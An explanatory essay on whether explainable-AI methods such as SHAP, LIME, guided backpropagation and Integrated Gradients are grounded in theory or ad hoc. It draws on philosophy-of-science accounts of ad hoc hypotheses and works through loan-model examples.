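# How to judge whether a method for explaining AI models rests on theory or is ad hoc

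## What it means for an explanation method to be general or ad hoc

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods that help people understand why a trained model produced a given output. Most large models are too complex to read directly. A neural network (a model built from layers of simple numerical units) can contain billions of unlabelled learned numbers. An explanation method takes such a model, usually with one input, and returns an account of the model's behaviour that a person can follow, such as a list of scores or a diagram of internal parts.

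Explanations of this sort are post hoc, meaning that they are produced after training, for a model that nobody designed to be readable. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, whose logic anyone can follow by reading it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way, so post hoc methods are often the only tools. They also argue that the field should stop giving priority to new ad hoc methods and work on its foundations. Whether they are right depends partly on what "ad hoc" means. People use the term for two different complaints, that a method works in only one setting and that nobody has a good reason for its steps.

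### A loan model and four kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The average estimate is 70%, but one applicant gets 45%, and the bank turns her down. A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Here, her income might score −30 percentage points and her age +5.

The two scores add up to −25, the gap between her 45% and the average of 70%. Researchers call this property completeness. The average applicant is the *baseline*, the reference input that stands for a feature being absent. Someone has to choose the baseline, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices, including an input of all zeros, the population mean, a random draw from the training data and, for pictures, a blurred copy.

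The choice of baseline matters even when the model is trivial. If a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it, because only that input differs from the baseline. Both results are valid because they come from different comparisons, just as "why did she score below the average applicant?" and "why did she score below the applicants we approved?" are different questions.

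An attribution score also describes the model, and does not predict what would happen if the applicant found a better-paid job. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference, and that interpreting these associations as causal requires further assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

People want such scores to be *faithful*, meaning that they agree with what the model computes or does. If the bank's model ignores age, a score of +5 for age is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible to a loan officer. Faithfulness is harder to test than to define. Researchers randomise the model's weights, alter the inputs that scored highest, or retrain the model without those inputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass some of these tests and fail others.

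Three other families of explanation come up often:

- *Counterfactual explanations* describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output: with a slightly higher income, the applicant would have got the loan. The objective is unusually precise. It can still produce useless advice, for instance that she should be ten years older.
- *Concept-based methods* describe a model's behaviour in larger units than raw inputs, such as "steady employment". Many now use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's internal activations (the numbers its units produce while processing an input) as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at which inputs switch a feature on, and give it a name.
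- *Circuit analysis* looks for a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour. The usual check is to disable or alter components and see whether the behaviour changes as the proposed circuit predicts.

### Scope and grounding

The *scope* of a method is the range of models, data and tasks it applies to. Its *grounding* is how far its steps follow from a stated target and stated assumptions. A method is scenario-specific if its scope is narrow, and ad hoc if it is poorly grounded, meaning that someone chose some of its steps only because they gave the wanted result. A common symptom of poor grounding is a *free parameter*, a setting that the method's theory does not determine and the user must choose.

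Earlier lists of desirable properties for explanation methods covered the range of models a method can handle, but mostly left out whether it rests on theory. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted an explainer to be model-agnostic, meaning that it can treat any model as a black box. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, a survey by Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), lists four desirable properties: fidelity, interpretability, generalizability and explanatory power. It defines generalizability as the range of network architectures a method can handle, and ranks model-agnostic methods highest. *Model-Specific vs Model-Agnostic Explainers*, an online handbook entry by Pratesi and Guidotti, gives "generalizable" as a synonym for model-agnostic.

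This is accurate as a description of scope. But fidelity, the item on Ras and colleagues' list that comes closest to grounding, concerns only whether the explanation matches the model, and not whether anyone could say beforehand why the method should produce a match. A reader using only that list would rate a method based on a guess above one supported by a proof if the first worked for neural networks of every design and the second for just one, because the list has no item for theoretical support.

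### Four methods that separate the two

Four well-known attribution methods fill all the combinations.

| | Steps derived from a stated theory | Steps include heuristic choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Any model** | KernelSHAP | LIME |
| **One kind of model** | TreeSHAP | Guided backpropagation |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which only needs to query the model. KernelSHAP replaces some of the applicant's features with background values, records the output, and repeats this for many combinations of features. It then fits a linear model to the results by weighted regression and uses the coefficients as the scores.

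The weights in that regression come from a proof. Lundberg and Lee set three requirements: the scores must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. Game theorists devised these values to divide a joint payoff among players by averaging what each player adds over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee then worked out the weights that make the regression return those values.

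Even the uniqueness result holds only once someone has chosen what it means for a feature to be absent. By default, KernelSHAP fills in absent features from background data as if features were independent. Income and age are not independent, so the procedure may query the bank's model about a 19-year-old on a surgeon's salary, a combination that was not in its training data. Sarpong and Commey regard the choice of how to treat absent features as often the most consequential one in the Shapley family.

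A narrow method such as TreeSHAP can be equally well grounded. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes how it computes the same Shapley values, but only for models that combine many decision trees. In a general model, the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. Restricting the method to trees makes exact calculation practical, because a tree's branching structure lets an algorithm track all the combinations at once. For 1,000 trees of depth ten over 100 features, an exact explanation took 0.08 seconds.

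Older attribution methods for trees have the same narrow scope and weaker grounding. One of them, the Saabas method, follows a path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output when the tree splits on it. Lundberg and colleagues tried it on a toy model of disease risk. In version A, the risk is 80 if the patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Version B adds 10 points for a cough, so cough matters more and the tree splits on it first. This change in split order lowers the credit cough receives. For a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas calculation gives cough 40 points in version A but only 25 in version B, while TreeSHAP raises cough's credit from 30 to 35 for the same patient.

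LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016, applies as broadly as KernelSHAP and uses nearly the same machinery. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and fits a simple linear model. Even a very complicated model may be roughly linear in a small enough neighbourhood. LIME differs from KernelSHAP in how it determines the weights, which depend on a width that sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. Ribeiro and colleagues gave no rule for choosing this width.

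Later work suggests that this is a serious omission. In a case close to the loan example, *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports LIME scores on a data set of 1,000 German credit records with 20 features, where a slight change in the width could change the scores a great deal. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a mathematical analysis of the version for tables of data, showed that a score can even change sign, so that a feature counts in the applicant's favour at one width and against her at another. That analysis recommends large widths and finds the software's default satisfactory on those grounds. But at a large width every altered copy gets about the same weight, so the calculation no longer reflects the neighbourhood, which was the point of the method. At very small widths, *s-LIME* (2022) found that all the scores on a data set about wine became zero. According to *Conditional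 Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), there is still no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width.

A method can be partly grounded in theory and partly ad hoc, as LIME is. It has a stated target (a simple model that matches the original near one input) and a formula that trades closeness of fit against simplicity, but no theory that determines what counts as "near".

Guided backpropagation is narrow and heuristic. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to picture what the higher layers of an image-recognition network respond to. Ordinary backpropagation works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the activity of a chosen unit. These networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative numbers into zero, so calculus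 requires the backward signal to stop at any ReLU unit whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also stops the signal wherever the signal itself is negative, which calculus does not require.

In guided backpropagation, Springenberg and colleagues removed negative signals, which come from units that reduce the activity under study, to leave only what increases it. This extra step is not part of the definition of a gradient, and they acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient. They justified the rule by the sharper pictures it produced. Sharpness is a reasonable basis for choosing a visualisation aid, but it is weak evidence that the picture shows what the model relied on, and the method later did badly when researchers randomised the model's weights.

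### What people mean by a link to theory

Authors who describe an explanation method as theoretically motivated can mean several things, and the differences matter more than the shared phrase.

The strictest form of theoretical support is *derivation from axioms*, which means stating the properties any acceptable explanation must have and then proving that only one method has them. The values that KernelSHAP estimates were derived this way. The proof holds regardless of the data set or how good the pictures look. Its usefulness still depends on whether the axioms are right for the user and on whatever they leave open, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

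A weaker link is being a *special case of a known framework*. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, so we can compare them on common terms. But fitting the framework only determines the form of the explanation, and does not justify each step of a method invented for other reasons. LIME, with its usual settings, still breaks at least one of Lundberg and Lee's requirements, and they describe those settings as chosen heuristically.

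Other methods *estimate a quantity defined beforehand*, so their error can be measured. One way to approximate Shapley values is to draw random orders in which features join, and statistical theory gives the rate at which the error shrinks as the number of draws grows. For tree models, the estimates can also be compared with the exact values from TreeSHAP. Anybody can check a counterfactual explanation in a similar way, by feeding the altered application to the bank's model and seeing whether the decision changes. These checks don't show whether the quantity was worth estimating.

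Finally, a method may rely on *borrowed vocabulary*, using a theory's terms without its guarantees. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that concept-based methods seldom define "concept", a word with a long history in psychology and philosophy. They make a similar point about SAEs, whose users must choose how sparse the features should be without any formal account of how that choice affects the explanation. A method can also be grounded in theory in some cases and ad hoc in others, under the same name. According to Sarpong and Commey, DeepSHAP, a fast relative of KernelSHAP for neural networks, matches the Shapley values in some restricted cases and is an empirical heuristic elsewhere.

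A method can have more than one of these links, or have one for its definition and none for its justification. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) finds the second case in layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method for neural networks. Its developers defined an explanation mathematically, as a sum of terms, one for each input, but supported the method mostly by showing that the pictures it produced looked good.

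To decide whether one of these links to theory is a reason to trust a method, we can first ask whether a bad method could have the same link. Any method can use a theory's vocabulary, and almost any method that returns one number per feature can fit a framework that requires little else. It is harder to derive a method from axioms or to make it estimate a defined target. The value of doing so depends on whether the axioms or the target match what the user wanted to know, and on how much the remaining free parameters can change the answer.

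## Arguments from the philosophy of science

A step in an explanation method is ad hoc if someone chose it only because it gives the result they wanted. Philosophers developed this criticism for scientific hypotheses, and it isn't obvious that it also applies to software.

Some of the confusion comes from "ad hoc" having two meanings. Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, contrasts philosophers' use of the term with the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, "formed, arranged, or done for a particular purpose only". Being ad hoc in the dictionary's sense is not a fault. A university committee set up to choose one professor is ad hoc in this sense, and so is TreeSHAP, which works only for tree models. When philosophers call a hypothesis ad hoc, they object to the reasons for it, not to how narrow it is.

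### Why philosophers distrust ad hoc hypotheses

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that some possible observation would refute it. When an observation contradicts a theory, its defenders can usually save it by adding an assumption. Popper allowed this only if the amended theory was at least as testable as the original. An assumption that only explains away the failure makes the theory harder to refute and less informative.

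One of Popper's examples of an ad hoc hypothesis comes from physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for a difference in the speed of light along and across the Earth's motion, which the theory of the time predicted, and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then suggested that moving objects shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the difference. Adolf Grünbaum later pointed out that this suggestion was testable, because an apparatus with arms of unequal length should still show an effect. Physicists had built such an apparatus by 1932 and saw no effect. The shrinkage hypothesis still strikes many people as a textbook case of an ad hoc hypothesis, so the complaint against it can't be only that it gave up testability.

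Imre Lakatos set a stricter standard, by which a change to a theory is progress if it makes new predictions and at least some of them come true. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to it. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

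Le Verrier proposed Neptune and Vulcan for much the same reason, but Neptune passes Lakatos's test and Vulcan fails it. This is a problem if we want the test to pick out ad hoc hypotheses. There is also some doubt that successful predictions deserve special credit at all. Schindler, in *Predictivism and Avoidance of Ad Hoc-ness*, describes protection against ad hoc hypotheses as one reason to give them such credit, but notes historical evidence against doing so, most of it indirect.

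Samuel Schindler's own account handles the two planets better. In *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018), he rejects attempts to define ad hocness as a lack of testability, independent support or unity, or as a matter of taste. He proposes that a hypothesis is ad hoc if it does not cohere with the theory it was introduced to save, or with the background theories of its time. He defends this proposal further in *A Coherentist Conception of Ad Hoc Hypotheses*. Newton's theory gives a reason to expect that something is pulling on a planet that leaves its course, so neither Neptune nor Vulcan was ad hoc. Whether the shrinkage hypothesis was ad hoc depends on how good a reason physicists had to expect the shrinkage. Lorentz argued that motion might alter the forces that hold solid objects together in the same way it alters electrical forces, but he had no separate evidence for this.

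Coherence in this sense is close to grounding. A step in a method is grounded when the theory behind the method, or something we already know, gives a reason for it.

An ad hoc hypothesis can still be true. Physicists long complained that the Higgs mechanism, the part of particle physics that accounts for the masses of elementary particles, was ad hoc. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Higgs Mechanism*, Friederich, Harlander and Karaca conclude that this complaint never rested on a clear definition, although it drew on sound principles of the field. In 2012 physicists at CERN announced a particle of the predicted kind. Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, seemed less ad hoc but did not exist. Ad hocness is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, but it matters little once we have that evidence.

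### Ad hocness as overfitting

In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended the same distrust on statistical grounds, because ad hoc theories tend to predict badly. Every data set mixes a lasting pattern with noise, or accidents that won't recur. A model with many adjustable parameters can overfit, which means that it fits the noise as well as the pattern and so predicts new data poorly despite matching the old data closely.

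Forster and Sober built on a correction by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It starts from a model's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed data once its parameters have their best values. This is usually a negative number, and closer to zero means a better fit. It overstates how well the model will do on new data, on average by about one unit per adjustable parameter, so Akaike's score subtracts one unit for each:

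score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose one model of loan repayment has 3 parameters and a log-likelihood of −100, and another has 7 parameters and a log-likelihood of −98. Subtracting the number of parameters from the log-likelihood gives scores of −103 and −105, so the smaller model scores higher even though the larger one fits better. The four extra parameters improved the fit by 2 units, which is about what four useless parameters would add on average by fitting noise. An assumption that someone adds to a theory to accommodate one awkward result works like one of these extra parameters.

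The correction has a loophole. If we freeze all seven parameters of the larger model at their best values, the log-likelihood is still −98, but there are no adjustable parameters left to penalize. The resulting score of −98 beats both of the others, even though the frozen model makes exactly the same predictions as the 7-parameter model. Forster and Sober raised a version of this problem themselves. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* says the problem arises from breaking a general rule that trading fit against simplicity works only among models we have some reason to consider apart from the current data. The frozen model breaks this rule because its seven parameter values come from that data.

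Developers of explanation methods can use the same loophole, perhaps without noticing. A developer might try twenty settings, keep the one whose explanations look best, and ship it as the default. The user then sees a method with nothing to adjust. To judge whether a method is ad hoc, we therefore need to know how its fixed values were chosen as well as how many free parameters it has.

The advice to judge a method on cases that weren't used to tune it still applies to explanation methods, even though Akaike's formula can't be used for most of them. Most explanation methods don't assign probabilities to data, so they have no log-likelihood to correct.

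### Unification as an ideal

Philosophers who distrust ad hoc hypotheses tend to admire theories that account for many things at once. Carl Hempel saw unification as a main driver of scientific progress. To explain why, Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. For example, the behaviour of molecules explains both the relation between a gas's pressure and its volume and the rate at which the gas escapes through a small hole, which once had to be accepted as two independent facts.

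Facts are hard to count, because anyone can join two laws with an "and" and call the result one law. In 1981, Philip Kitcher therefore proposed counting patterns of argument instead. He held that the best set of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, and that each pattern must be strict enough that it can't derive just anything. "God willed it" doesn't unify anything under this account, because it fits every event.

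Critics object that unification, unlike explanation, has no direction. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. We can just as well calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Kitcher answered that we already explain the heights of objects by how they came to be that way, so reasoning from shadows would add a pattern of argument but no new conclusions. Eric Barnes replied with cases where this defence fails. With Newton's laws, we can calculate a planet's past positions from its future ones as easily as the reverse, and both patterns cover the same facts, yet the future positions do not explain the past ones. Explanation seems to require causation as well, which a shared form can't supply for either orbits or attribution scores.

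Not all philosophers list unification among the marks of a good explanation. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) compares several published lists. Those of Peter Lipton (1991) and Stathis Psillos (2002) include unification by name, while those of William Newton-Smith (1981) and Paul Thagard (1989) do not. Philosophers seem to agree on the related idea that a good explanation leaves out messy detail, but Clarke (2015), in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, argues that this agreement is illusory because they have four different kinds of abstractness in mind.

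### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn many of these ideas into formulas. Their subject is mechanistic interpretability, the part of XAI that looks for causal explanations in a network's internal workings, including circuits and SAEs. Their motive was practical, because two research groups had proposed seemingly valid but mutually inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, and it is hard to justify choosing either without agreed criteria.

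Their Explanatory Virtues Framework lists properties that, in their view, make an explanation more likely to be true. The properties come from four sources:

- Bayesian accounts, which judge an explanation by its prior probability and by how probable it makes the data. Co-explanation and unification belong here.
- Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which here means success on data that the explainer had not seen.
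- David Deutsch's demand that an explanation be hard to vary, together with Popper's that it be falsifiable.
- The nomological (law-based) account of Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 described explaining a fact as deducing it from premises that include a general law.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require every explanation to be falsifiable and to trace a causal mechanism. Among those that do, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

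**Co-explanation** measures how far an explanation E ties separate observations together:

co-explanation = log [ P(all observations together | E) ÷ product of each P(observation | E) ]

If, according to E, the bank's decisions on two sisters always agree and each is as likely to be yes as no, then two approvals have a joint probability of 0.5. The product of their separate probabilities is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit. For two unrelated coin tosses, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0 bits. Unification is the average of this logarithm over the observations that could occur. For the sisters it is also 1 bit, because two refusals give the same value as two approvals.

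If E predicts both outcomes with certainty, the joint and separate probabilities are all 1, so co-explanation is log 1 = 0. The formula therefore gives the same score of zero to a short law from which every observation follows exactly and to a complete record of the network's arithmetic for each input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use such a record as an example of an explanation that is accurate and falsifiable but neither simple nor unifying. Friedman and Kitcher would have considered the short law highly unifying. The formula matches their ideal only when E leaves some uncertainty about the outcomes.

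A high figure isn't always a good sign, either. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), who supplied the Bayesian part of the framework, use it to explain why conspiracy theories, which connect unrelated facts through a hidden cause, appeal to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such theories lack simplicity.

**Being hard to vary** is Deutsch's answer to easy excuses. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter spends part of each year in the underworld. Anyone could swap the gods, or the reason for the grief, and keep the same prediction. In the modern explanation, by the tilt of the Earth's axis, changing a detail changes what we should observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

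hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k measures complexity. This has the same shape as Akaike's score, with complexity in place of the parameter count. Suppose that an explanation has a log-accuracy of −100 bits and takes 20 bits to describe, so that hv is −120. An extra clause improves the accuracy by 3 bits and costs 8 bits to state, which gives −125. Dropping an existing clause saves 5 bits and loses 12 in accuracy, which gives −127. If every small edit lowers the total like this, each part of the explanation is doing some work.

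The choice of k is open. We could count the entities in the explanation, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. The choice of k is therefore a free parameter in a test meant to expose free parameters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* surveys many such measures and many attempts to justify a preference for simple theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that defining simplicity is an unsolved problem. They also give an example where the definition mattered. Assessing SAEs by description length instead of the number of active features gave researchers, among other benefits, a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary.

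The *appeal to general laws* is judged by a three-level rubric instead of a formula. A method gets the highest rating if it explicitly builds in established laws or principles, or reuses the same laws in several places. It gets the middle rating if the connection is indirect and little used, and the lowest if it accounts for the data without reference to general principles. A law here must hold in all cases, and not by coincidence. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, while "all members of this school board are bald" would be a coincidence even if it were true.

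This criterion comes closest to what people want from a theory-linked method, but it is hard to apply. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, recalls that Hempel and Oppenheim's model of explanation proved inadequate and that no agreed theory has replaced it. He also found no satisfactory answer to why large networks do well on new data instead of memorising their training examples. A method may get a low rating only because nobody has yet found the laws it would need.

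### Measuring ad hocness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also turn Schindler's account into a number. Somebody has an explanation E and background theories B, and adds a hypothesis H to deal with an awkward observation. H must make that observation more probable than E alone did. The ad hocness of H is then

P(H) − P(H | E, B),

the amount by which the explanation and the background lower the probability of H.

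Suppose analysts believe the bank's model relies mainly on income, then find a well-paid applicant it refused. They add the hypothesis that the model discounts income from new jobs, which they initially give a probability of 0.30.

| What the analysts know about the training data | P(H given E and B) | Ad hocness |
|---|---|---|
| People in new jobs repaid as reliably as anyone | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Nothing that bears on new jobs | 0.30 | 0 |
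| People in new jobs defaulted more often | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The score of zero conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's verbal definition. They call H ad hoc when neither the explanation nor the background gives evidence for it. That is true when the analysts know nothing about new jobs, but the formula gives a positive score only if there is evidence *against* H. Many of the hypotheses that people call ad hoc are probably ones that the theory gives no reason to expect or to doubt, and the formula treats all of these as neutral. Calling H ad hoc unless E and B raise its probability would be closer to the verbal definition.

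The scale is also unreliable. A probability can't fall below zero, so the score can never exceed P(H). A far-fetched hypothesis with a starting probability of 0.001 gets at most 0.001, while the reasonable idea about new jobs can get 0.20. A low score may mean that a hypothesis fits the theory, or that it was implausible from the start.

### How four methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the whole framework to SAEs, circuits, clustering and compact proofs. Clustering sorts similar inputs or activations into groups and treats each group as one case. Compact proofs convert an explanation produced by another method into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the model. A better explanation yields a stronger guarantee from a shorter calculation.

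| Method | Causal mechanism | Appeal to general laws | A weakness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Poor | Poor | It groups inputs without tracing causes |
| SAEs | Moderate | Poor | Some features may barely affect the output, so they act as free parameters |
| Circuits | Good | Poor | Researchers mostly study circuits singly and seldom relate them to one another |
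| Compact proofs | Good | Moderate | Nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models |

They also rate clustering, SAEs and circuits as poor on unification. They rate compact proofs as good on being hard to vary, and clustering and SAEs as moderate.

These ratings are the two authors' own judgement. Others can rate the methods with the same rubric, but they could easily disagree about how to apply a phrase such as "limited effort to avoid ad-hoc explanations". Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs, which received the best ratings. The ratings concern whether people who use a method look for a given virtue, so a good rating doesn't guarantee that their explanations will have it.

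The argument from unification favours explanations that share parts. It gives no particular support to methods that work on any model, so the poor marks for unification do not mean that these methods are too narrow. LIME can handle any model, but it fits a new linear model for each applicant, so a thousand applicants get a thousand unconnected explanations. Circuit analysis of a single network can do better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention induction heads, components of language models that help to continue a repeated pattern and that a single model reuses for many tasks. An explanation that includes them can cover several behaviours with the same part. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a classification of explanations in language-model research, likewise treats the scope of generalization as a separate axis.

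### Can a method be ad hoc at all?

LIME is a procedure, so unlike a hypothesis or an explanation, it can't be true or false, and it can't be given a probability from which to work out how ad hoc it is. Philosophers have done little to extend their definitions of "ad hoc" to procedures. *Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* points out that many of these definitions apply only to replies to an awkward observation, although people in different fields probably mean roughly the same thing when they call a solution ad hoc.

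Defenders of purpose-built methods can also argue that a method is an instrument, and that an instrument can be sound even if it has only one use. A clinical thermometer covers only a few degrees around body temperature, so it can't measure the temperature of an oven. Its maker adjusted the scale until the readings were right. People used thermometers for some two centuries before physicists had a satisfactory theory of temperature.

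I find no good answer to this if the demand is that every step of a method must follow from a theory.

 

The objection does not remove the need for reasons, because anyone who uses an instrument relies on a hypothesis about what it measures. A nurse who takes a reading of 39 degrees as a sign of fever assumes that the thermometer responds to body temperature and to little else. A loan officer who tells the applicant that her income counted against her by 30 percentage points assumes that the score of −30 reflects what the bank's model does with income, compared with the average applicant. That assumption can be false, and the officer can hold it for good or bad reasons.

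Calibration differs from ad hoc tuning because it checks an instrument against a value known independently of it. A thermometer's maker, for example, adjusts the scale against the temperature of melting ice. A developer could calibrate LIME in a similar way by building a model that ignores age and checking which kernel widths give age a score near zero. Picking the width whose scores match loan officers' expectations is ad hoc tuning, because the officers may be wrong about the model.

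Once we state the hypothesis behind a use, the philosophers' tests apply to it. If a user changes the width whenever the scores look implausible, no scores could ever count against the method, which is the fault Popper objected to. By Lakatos's standard, a width chosen on some applicants must also give accurate results for others. Even people who care only about usefulness need this check. *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* (Sober 2002) presents predictive accuracy as the goal of Akaike's approach, and a model can predict accurately without being true. But whether it will keep predicting accurately is a factual question that a good fit to past cases doesn't settle.

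None of this counts against narrow methods, since a narrow claim is often easier to test than a broad one.

Räz accepts that explanations depend on context, including the kind of model, the field of application, the audience and the purpose. Much of this dependence is harmless. A loan applicant can choose which part of the system she wants explained, and can ask why she was refused rather than approved, but the answer still depends on the facts about the model. Räz rejects a more radical dependence, in which context also decides what counts as an admissible answer. If the applicant asks for the smallest changes that would have got her the loan, people can argue about what "smallest" means, but a correct answer has to draw on where the model's boundary between approval and refusal lies, whether or not she finds that answer satisfying.

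The need to explain models to different audiences makes this harder in practice. A full account of a large model would overwhelm a layperson, who therefore needs a shorter version. Räz notes that a short version can mislead readers if it doesn't disclose what it leaves out, and can overload them if it lists everything. He suggests pairing the short version with guidance from an expert, which takes more work than giving everyone the same explanation.

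Räz's distinction also helps to sort free parameters. The baseline of an attribution method sets what the input is compared with, and a user can say beforehand which comparison she means. LIME's kernel width is harder to defend in this way. Few loan officers or applicants have a neighbourhood size in mind when they ask for an explanation, so the person running the software chooses one, often after seeing the scores.

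## Methods derived from axioms

A derivation from axioms can support a claim about what a score measures before anyone sees the score. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), a set of axioms characterizes a method if only that method satisfies all of them. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients each have such a set. The mathematics of both comes from economics, where the problem was to divide a shared payoff or cost.

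### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered a game in which any group of players can form and earn a payoff. Write v(S) for the payoff of group S, with a payoff of zero for a group of nobody. In an explanation, the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S, minus its output when it has none. Four axioms govern how the players divide the payoff:

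- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the payoff of the full group. In XAI this is completeness.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if we combine two games by adding their payoffs, each player's shares add up too.

Exactly one formula satisfies all four. Among n players, the share of player i is

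φ(i) = sum, over every group S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the size of the group. The difference v(S with i) − v(S) is what i adds by joining S. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The proof that no other formula works is short. It starts with a simple game in which the payoff is 1 if everyone in some group T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable and their shares must add up to 1, so each gets 1 divided by the size of T. Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity fixes the shares in those games too. Sarpong and Commey note that the same argument recurs in later characterizations.

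The model f = x1·x2 is one of these simple games. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the baseline is (0, 0). If x1 joins first, the output stays at 0 until x2 joins and raises it to 1, so x2 gets all the credit. If x2 joins first, x1 gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each input 1/2.

### Integrated Gradients

The Shapley value is slow to compute for large inputs. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and adding them one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) derived a faster method for neural networks from a different set of axioms.

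They started from two problems with gradients. A common shortcut multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. For the product model at (1, 1), both gradients are 1, so each input scores 1. The scores add up to 2, but the output rose by only 1, which breaks completeness. Gradients can also miss an effect entirely. One example is a model whose output equals its single input x up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so x scores 0.

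Sundararajan and colleagues required *sensitivity*, meaning that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Guided backpropagation fails this requirement. They also required *implementation invariance*, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation and a similar method called DeepLIFT fail this second requirement.

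Integrated Gradients satisfies both. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x(i), taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′), dα

For the product model, the line runs through the points (α, α). The gradient with respect to x1 is x2, which equals α on this line and averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying this average by the change in x1, which is 1, gives a score of 1/2, the same as the Shapley value. In the model that levels off, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying by the change in the input, which is 2, gives a score of 1, the full rise in the output.

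The scores always add up to the change in output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the calculation is easy to check. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 points. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, the user adds more points. The number of points is a setting, but nobody can tune it to get a preferred explanation, because the sum approaches the correct answer as points are added.

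The uniqueness proof for Integrated Gradients has two steps. Sundararajan and colleagues first cited a result that only *path methods*, which add up gradients along some route from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and a rule that unused inputs score zero. They then proved that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The proof does not rule out averages over several routes, which can satisfy the same conditions. The Shapley value is one such average, taken over all the routes that switch one feature at a time from its baseline value to its actual value.

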